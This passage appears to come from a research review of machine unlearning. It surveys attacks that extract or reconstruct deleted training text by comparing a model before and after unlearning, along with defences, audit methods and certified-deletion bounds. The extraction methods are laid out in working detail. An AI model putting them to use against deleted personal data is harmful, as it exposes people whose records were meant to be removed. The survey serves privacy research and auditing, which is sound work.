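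The conditions favoured the attacker. The texts were very short, and the attacker has to know or guess the original's length because the candidate has the same number of token positions. The attacker also knows the unlearning algorithm, which Hu and colleagues did not assume. The weight difference came from unlearning a single text, and when the developer unlearned eight together, ROUGE-1 on Pythia fell to about 19 to 29%.

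The reconstructions for the KL method are puzzling because the method's gradient is zero at the original weights, which leaves the cosine similarity undefined. Du and colleagues report no reconstructions after retraining, where the image results suggest this attack would do badly.

### Extracting text after exact retraining

Comparing the models' outputs avoids the problem of randomness in their weights. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues compared language models this way well before TULA. They scored a phrase by adding up how much more probable each of its words was under one model than under the other, then searched for the phrases with the highest scores. In one test, they trained a model on 20 million tokens of Reddit comments, then retrained it with 940 newsgroup messages added. Given the word "Turkey", the search returned "Turkey searched an American plane" as its second result. The phrase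 occurred six times in the messages and never in the Reddit comments. A search using only the updated model did not return it in the top 10,000 results. The same method applies to deletion, with the order of the two models reversed.

Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of comparison to exact unlearning in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, later retitled *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*. They fine-tuned Microsoft's Phi-1.5 and Meta's Llama2-7b on a dataset, then went back to the same pretrained weights and fine-tuned each model on the dataset with a random 10% removed. The attacker knows the start of a forgotten passage, usually the first half, and generates the rest one token at a time.

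The method treats the old model as a blend of the new model and the forgotten data. If $p_{\text{old}}$ is proportional to $p_{\text{new}}^{1-\lambda}q^{\lambda}$, where $q$ is the distribution of the forgotten text and $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1, then up to a constant

$$\log q = \log p_{\text{new}} + w\,(\log p_{\text{old}} - \log p_{\text{new}}), \qquad w = 1/\lambda.$$

At $w=1$ the score is the old model's probability. A larger $w$ raises the scores of words that the old model gives a higher probability than the new one does. Suppose that for the next word in a medical note the old model gives "flu" a probability of 0.30 and "cyst" 0.20, while the new model gives them 0.30 and 0.02. The old model alone would produce "flu". With $w=2$ the scores are $p_{\text{old}}^2/p_{\text{new}}$, or 0.3 for "flu" and 2 for "cyst", so the attack picks "cyst".

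Ratios of tiny probabilities can be misleading. A nonsense token with a probability of one in a million under the old model and one in ten trillion under the new would score 10 and be chosen. Wu and colleagues therefore consider only tokens whose probability under the old model is at least a hundred-thousandth of the most likely token's, which rules this one out.

The table shows the percentage of forgotten passages for which each attack recovered the whole of the missing part.

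| Data and model | New model only | Old model only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, Phi | 0.4 | 10.1 | 22.4 |
| News articles, Llama | 1.3 | 38.4 | 43.8 |
| Invented author biographies, Phi | 0.5 | 7.0 | 12.0 |
| Invented author biographies, Llama | 1.0 | 9.3 | 13.3 |
| Biology papers, Phi | 0.9 | 6.9 | 19.2 |
| Biology papers, Llama | 0.6 | 5.0 | 7.5 |

An attacker can extract almost nothing from the retrained model alone, as expected. Some passages can already be extracted from the old model, and using both models increases the amount extracted by 14% to 178%. The gain was smaller when the old model had trained for longer and memorised more, because less text remained for the comparison to recover. On synthetic medical records, with the attacker knowing details such as a patient's name, birth date and visit date, exact recovery rose from 14% to 21%.

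Wu and colleagues also compared unlearning methods, using Phi and the author biographies. The attack recovered 7.0% of the passages from the old model alone and 12.0% when it also used the retrained model. With a model unlearned by gradient ascent instead, it recovered only 7.3%, and with one unlearned by NPO, 8.0%. These two methods had badly damaged performance on the remaining data, so the resulting models were a poor guide to what a model without the forgotten passages would write. Adding a loss term to gradient ascent to protect the remaining data raised recovery to 9.0%. This is better evidence than the strict TULA-MI table that exact retraining can leak more than inexact unlearning, because the attack and measure are the same throughout and the damage to performance on the remaining data explains the difference.

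The attack needs a good deal of access. An attacker without the weights must have saved the old model's probabilities during an earlier extraction attempt. The best $w$ also differed between the models (2.0 for Phi and 1.4 for Llama), and Wu and colleagues found it by checking outputs against the true text. An attacker wouldn't have that text and would have to guess $w$, although the same two values worked on all three public datasets.

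### Defences

Limiting what an API returns helps against some attackers, but it can't stop a partner who has the model's weights. Chen and colleagues found that releasing only the predicted label made their attack little better than guessing, because deleting one record seldom changes a label. Releasing only the highest probability barely weakened the attack. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues found partial outputs a more promising defence, perhaps because their attacker has to search for unknown phrases and needs probabilities for many possible words.

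For that case, Hu and colleagues tried adding noise to the unlearning gradient, pruning the model, and fine-tuning it on 100 further images. They conclude that none of the three works without a large loss of accuracy. But on average, fine-tuning at a moderate learning rate blurred the reconstructions past their threshold for safety while accuracy rose by 6%. They tested only single images unlearned by one gradient step.

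Extraction after retraining has proved harder to prevent. Deleting in larger batches weakens both TULA-DR and the membership attack by Chen and colleagues, but it made little difference to the extraction attack by Wu and colleagues, because that attack works on each passage separately. Adding unrelated text during retraining, even ten times as much as the forget set, also made little difference. Strong noise in the retraining updates reduced extraction to about the level possible with the old model alone, but left the new model barely better on the remaining data than before any fine-tuning. No change to the new model can reduce extraction below what the old model alone allows, which was 38.4% of the passages for Llama and the news articles.

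## Judging what an audit result shows

Du and colleagues criticised earlier audits for being too lenient. Researchers have since found more ways that failed unlearning can pass an audit, and ways that an audit can reject a method that may have worked.

### Which examples the auditor chose

U-LiRA+ uses mislabeled examples because they are highly exposed, but this works only for classifiers. For models that write text, *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2024) looks for exposed examples among real emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company. Many of the emails contain phone numbers, and some area codes are far more common than others: Houston's 713 occurs 135,307 times, while Allentown's 484 occurs once. An auditor who picks emails at random will almost never test one with a rare code.

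Wei and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on 10,000 samples and unlearned 100 of them. They then repeated the experiment with the area codes in those 100 emails changed to the rarest one. Nothing else in the emails changed, so any extra leakage had to come from the area code. In a third run, they unlearned emails whose codes were already rare. They measured leakage by comparing the AUC of a membership attack on the unlearned model with its AUC on a retrained one:

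$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}.$$

Zero means the two models look the same to the attacker. A positive value means the model has kept something, and a negative value means unlearning overshot. The table gives the results for a loss-based attack.

| | Random emails | Same emails, rare code | Emails with naturally rare codes |
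|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, no unlearning | 0.190 | 0.283 | 0.340 |
| GPT-2, gradient ascent | 0.089 | 0.140 | 0.127 |
| Llama-2 7B, no unlearning | 0.060 | 0.242 | 0.172 |
| Llama-2 7B, gradient ascent | −0.562 | −0.430 | −0.464 |

Changing only the area code, from a common one to a rare one, raised GPT-2's leakage after gradient ascent by 57%. Wei and colleagues found at least 20% more leakage for rare data in most cases across their attacks, models and datasets. But gradient ascent removed about half of GPT-2's leakage whether the code was common or rare. The emails with the rare code leaked more afterward mainly because they had leaked more before.

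On Llama-2, gradient ascent overshot, leaving the random emails further from the retrained model than the rare ones. Perhaps the model had memorised the rare emails more firmly, so the same treatment moved them less. An auditor who tested only rare data would have missed the worst result. Wei and colleagues recommend testing all three groups and reporting the largest leakage.

Their experiments add evidence against random selection from text generation and from a larger model than Du and colleagues used. However, they measured leakage only by the AUC, which can be low even when a few emails are badly exposed.

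### What the test itself added

Some auditors try to show that unlearning failed by making the model produce the forgotten text. In a soft token attack, the auditor adds a few extra vectors, called soft tokens, to the prompt's embeddings and adjusts those vectors until the model outputs the target text. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tried this on TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about invented authors. They needed an average of 2.95 soft tokens to get an answer from a Llama 2 model trained on TOFU, and between 3.06 and 3.40 after unlearning by seven different methods. But they needed 3.07 for the original Llama 2, which had never seen the invented authors, so the attack's success doesn't show that the seven methods failed.

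They could also make a model output 150 random characters with a single soft token, and over 400 with ten. Encoding 150 characters drawn at random from 94 symbols takes fewer than 1,000 bits. A soft token in the Llama models they used is a list of 4,096 numbers, which can hold about 65,000 bits at 16 bits each. The auditor must know the target text to adjust these numbers, and in effect writes it into the prompt.

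Prompts made of ordinary tokens can carry less information, but they can also mislead an auditor. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) overfitted a copy of a small Llama model on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. They then used the copy and seven of the questions to search for a helpful prefix. Adding this prefix to the questions raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%, although that model had neither trained on the questions nor unlearned anything. Feng and colleagues take this as evidence that the prefix injected knowledge, but it may instead have made the model better at multiple-choice questions in general. Either way, the same rise in an unlearned model would not prove that it had kept what it was meant to forget.

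Further training can mislead auditors in a similar way. They sometimes fine-tune an unlearned model on data it was allowed to keep and check whether the forgotten knowledge returns. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model older than TOFU, on some multiple-choice questions about the invented authors. Its accuracy also rose on questions it had not trained on, so the questions must share patterns that help a model guess.

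An audit result also depends on the answer format. With an optimised prefix, an unlearned model scored 53.9% on WMDP-Bio when Feng and colleagues compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, but 26.3% when they judged the answer it wrote out. An auditor could therefore underrate the unlearning by using only the letter probabilities, or overrate it by using only written answers. Feng and colleagues recommend testing several formats and limiting how much information an attack may add.

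U-LiRA+ avoids the problem of added information because the auditor changes neither the model nor the prompt to suit a target. The auditor only reads the probability of a wrong label, in the same way for planted and unseen comments. Any information in the query therefore helps equally with both, and the near-zero detection rates for retrained models suggest that the procedure doesn't create detections by itself. TULA-DR optimises embeddings to match the change in the weights rather than a text that the attacker already knows. The problem of format remains, because Du and colleagues test only one label in one format.

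### Whether failed membership inference shows forgetting

Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, object to using membership inference to test unlearning. An ordinary attack learns to tell training examples from unseen ones, but the auditor applies it to unlearned examples, which are neither. Because the model was trained on these examples and then made to unlearn them, it may respond to them differently from any unseen example. An attack that classifies one as unseen therefore doesn't show that the model has forgotten it.

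Sun and colleagues support the objection with an upper bound on the auditor's error. Besides the attack's error on its own training data and a term for limited sample size, the bound contains

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}D_\infty(\mathcal{F}_t\,\|\,\mathcal{F}_u)},$$

where $\mathcal{F}_t$ is the distribution of features (numbers describing how the model responds to an example) on which the attack trained, $\mathcal{F}_u$ is the distribution for the unlearned examples, and $D_\infty$ is the logarithm of the largest ratio between the two. The term is zero if the distributions match.

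This is a fair criticism of audits that apply an ordinary membership attack to an unlearned model. It applies much less to U-LiRA and U-LiRA+, whose shadow models unlearn the example before the auditor fits the Gaussian. The auditor is then comparing unlearned models with each other, and the mismatch shrinks as the shadow models come to resemble the audited one. In the main experiments by Du and colleagues, the shadow models and the audited models came from the same set of 100. Sun and colleagues reply that modelling unlearned examples separately doesn't fully remove the mismatch, and that shadow models take too much computation. But a larger upper bound on the error doesn't show that the error actually occurs.

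The objection also concerns attacks that fail, but the main result of U-LiRA+ is a successful attack. The objection matters more for the KL method on Pythia, where U-LiRA+ detected almost nothing.

Sun and colleagues propose an audit without shadow models and report that it outperforms all the membership attacks they compared it with. It treats the features of the unlearned examples as a mixture,

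$$\mathcal{F}_u \approx (1-\rho)\,\mathcal{F}_m + \rho\,\mathcal{F}_n,$$

where $\mathcal{F}_m$ comes from training examples, $\mathcal{F}_n$ from unseen ones, and $\rho$ is the estimated degree of forgetting, between 0 and 1. The formula places unlearned examples between the other two groups, which sits badly with the objection that they can lie somewhere else. Suppose a feature averages 4 for training examples, 1 for unseen ones and −2 for unlearned ones. A simplified estimate that matched only these averages would give $\rho = 2$. Capping it at 1 would turn a clear overshoot into a perfect score.

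### Methods that come with a guarantee

Retraining passes U-LiRA+ almost automatically. Certified unlearning methods aim to prove that their result is close to retraining, at a lower cost. A method is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-certified if, for every set $S$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[M_{\text{unlearn}}\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M_{\text{retrain}}\in S]+\delta,$$

and the same holds with the two models swapped. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, the unlearned and retrained models have the same distribution. With $\delta$ still at zero, an $\varepsilon$ of 1 means that no outcome is more than 2.7 times as likely with one as with the other. At an $\varepsilon$ of 50 the factor is about $5\times10^{21}$, which offers no practical protection.

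Under this definition, if $\delta$ is zero, an attacker's true-positive rate can be at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the false-positive rate. Taken at face value, the 70% true-positive rate that Du and colleagues report at a 0.1% false-positive rate would therefore require an $\varepsilon$ of at least $\ln 700$, or about 6.6. However, their never-seen scores came from models that had unlearned other comments, and two unlearned models can each differ from the retrained one by a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$. Allowing for this halves the minimum $\varepsilon$ to about 3.3.

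Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, estimate a lower bound on $\varepsilon$ directly. They train a model on a random half of a pool of examples plus the remaining data, then unlearn that half. They then use a test like LiRA to guess which examples were in the half, and convert the number of correct guesses into a bound with 95% confidence. This method can refute a claimed guarantee if the bound is higher than the claimed $\varepsilon$, but it can't confirm one.

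On a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-100, methods without a valid guarantee often scored above 50. When the examples to be forgotten were a random sample, further training on the remaining data scored 81.5, and gradient ascent followed by such training scored 79.5. A method based on the curvature of the loss scored 142.5. Its inventors proved a guarantee for convex (bowl-shaped) losses, but the losses of neural networks aren't convex. The two methods whose guarantees cover neural networks, model clipping and rewind-to-delete, had very low bounds.

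The contrast is less sharp than it looks from these numbers. Model clipping scored about zero even with a target $\varepsilon$ of 100,000, which amounts to no guarantee. Either it unlearned far better than the target required, or the audit was too weak to detect a failure. Sarmasarkar and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are loose.

They also audited the two groups differently. For the methods without a guarantee, they guessed the status of single pictures from a pool of 4,500. For model clipping, they used six batches of 750 pictures because single pictures would have left too weak a trace. There are only 20 ways to choose three batches out of six, and by their formula, even a correct guess in all 100 runs would have given a bound of only about 3.2. Model clipping therefore could not have scored above 50, however badly it performed.

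Their only text model was a small network that predicts Shakespeare's plays one character at a time, and they tested only methods without a guarantee on it. The bounds ran from 0.17, for gradient ascent, to about 16. Gradient ascent had scored about 80 on images, so a method's pass on one model is poor evidence that it will pass on another. The KL method's results also differed between OPT and Pythia in the audits by Du and colleagues. It is still unknown whether a useful guarantee is possible for a large language model. Wei and colleagues consider the assumptions behind certified methods too restrictive for such models.

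### Proving a deletion without exposing it

An unlearned model can reveal what its developer removed, even to someone who never saw the old version. In *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025) made Llama 2 unlearn a single question and its answer. They then gave an attacker the new model and five questions, including the unlearned one. In this test, called FUMA, an attacker with the model's weights picked the unlearned question 99% of the time.

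The attack depends on the unlearning having been done with LoRA, a technique that adds small matrices to a model and trains only those. For each candidate question, the attacker computes the gradient and compares its size in the added matrices with its size in the rest of the model. An attacker who used only the overall size of the gradient was right 35 to 41% of the time, and one who saw only losses was right 15 to 23% of the time. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. In a harder test with 2,878 candidate questions about public figures, the LoRA attack found the right one for 27 of 30 models.

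Deepak and colleagues ran 600 passes over the one question, while Du and colleagues ran four to seven for gradient ascent and NPO, so the traces may have been unusually strong. Merging the added matrices into the other weights before release would probably also make the attack harder. The results suggest that a deletion is much easier to detect from the new weights than from the new model's outputs.

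To prove a deletion, a provider has to show some difference between the deleted text and other texts, and an attacker might exploit that same difference. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) tested eleven unlearning methods on TOFU against four criteria: whether the model stops giving the forgotten answers, whether it still performs well on the remaining data, whether its outputs hide what it unlearned, and whether the provider can show that unlearning took place. No method met all four. NPO fell short only on performance on the remaining data, while gradient ascent did not fully meet any of them.

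As evidence of deletion, Tiwary and colleagues use the average drop in log-probability over the tokens $A$ of an answer:

$$G(x,y)=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t\in A}\left[\log p_{\text{original}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log p_{\text{unlearn}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right].$$

If the probabilities of an answer's two tokens fall from 0.8 and 0.5 under the original model to 0.1 and 0.05 under the new one, $G$ is about 2.2. The provider shows that $G$ is higher for the deleted data than for the retained data.

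TULA-MI uses almost the same number as the provider's evidence. With cross-entropy as its score, it takes the absolute change in a label's log-probability between the original and unlearned models. The provider's evidence would therefore be equally useful to an attacker. Tiwary and colleagues assume that only the provider can compare the two models, and they measure leakage for an attacker who sees only the deployed one. Their leakage test doesn't cover a user who saved the old model's outputs.

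The proposed remedy has two stages. The first applies to methods that leave too small a gap, and trains the unlearned model further until $G$ is at least 6 on the forget set, meaning the probability of a typical token has fallen by a factor of about 400. In the second, the original model drafts an answer to a user's question. If $G$ for the draft is above a threshold, the system rejects the draft and tries again with the rejected words blocked. The remedy improved the average result on all four criteria.

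However, the original model, which trained on the text, stays in use, and anyone who obtains its weights gets a model that the text still influences. A large $G$ is also weak evidence, because the provider trains its other model to produce one. A model retrained without the text might show a much smaller drop. A large $G$ proves only that the provider made the text improbable under one of its two models, not that it deleted the text's influence.

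### What the developer meant to remove

Yoon and colleagues argue that researchers should use "unlearning" only when the aim is to match a model retrained without a precisely specified set of data. Much work under that name has other aims. Suppression makes chosen outputs less probable, editing replaces one fact with another, and refusal training teaches a model to decline certain questions. Filters, such as the one Tiwary and colleagues add, control what users see without changing the original weights.

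The U-LiRA+ result bears on deletion for privacy, which is unlearning in this strict sense. Yoon and colleagues class gradient ascent and NPO as suppression, so Du and colleagues' findings partly show that suppression often doesn't achieve deletion. Suppression may still serve its own purpose. A publisher who wants a chatbot to stop reproducing its articles needs to know whether it still does, which U-LiRA+ doesn't measure. A company that trains its chatbot to refuse questions about making bombs is enforcing a policy rather than deleting particular texts, so it doesn't matter much if users can tell that the chatbot was trained to refuse.

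Tests of suppression are poor evidence of deletion. In these tests, a lower ROUGE score on questions about the forgotten material often counts as better. As Yoon and colleagues point out, a model retrained without that material can still give partly correct answers, so a model that refuses every question scores lower than the retrained model it is supposed to match.

They also describe influence that goes beyond the texts themselves. Suppose a developer trains a model on worked mathematical solutions without permission and later has to remove them. The developer could block the answers to those problems while the model kept the general skill it had gained. A retrained model would have that skill only if the remaining data taught it. U-LiRA+ is badly suited to detecting the retained skill because it relies on wrong labels, which teach a model almost nothing about other examples.
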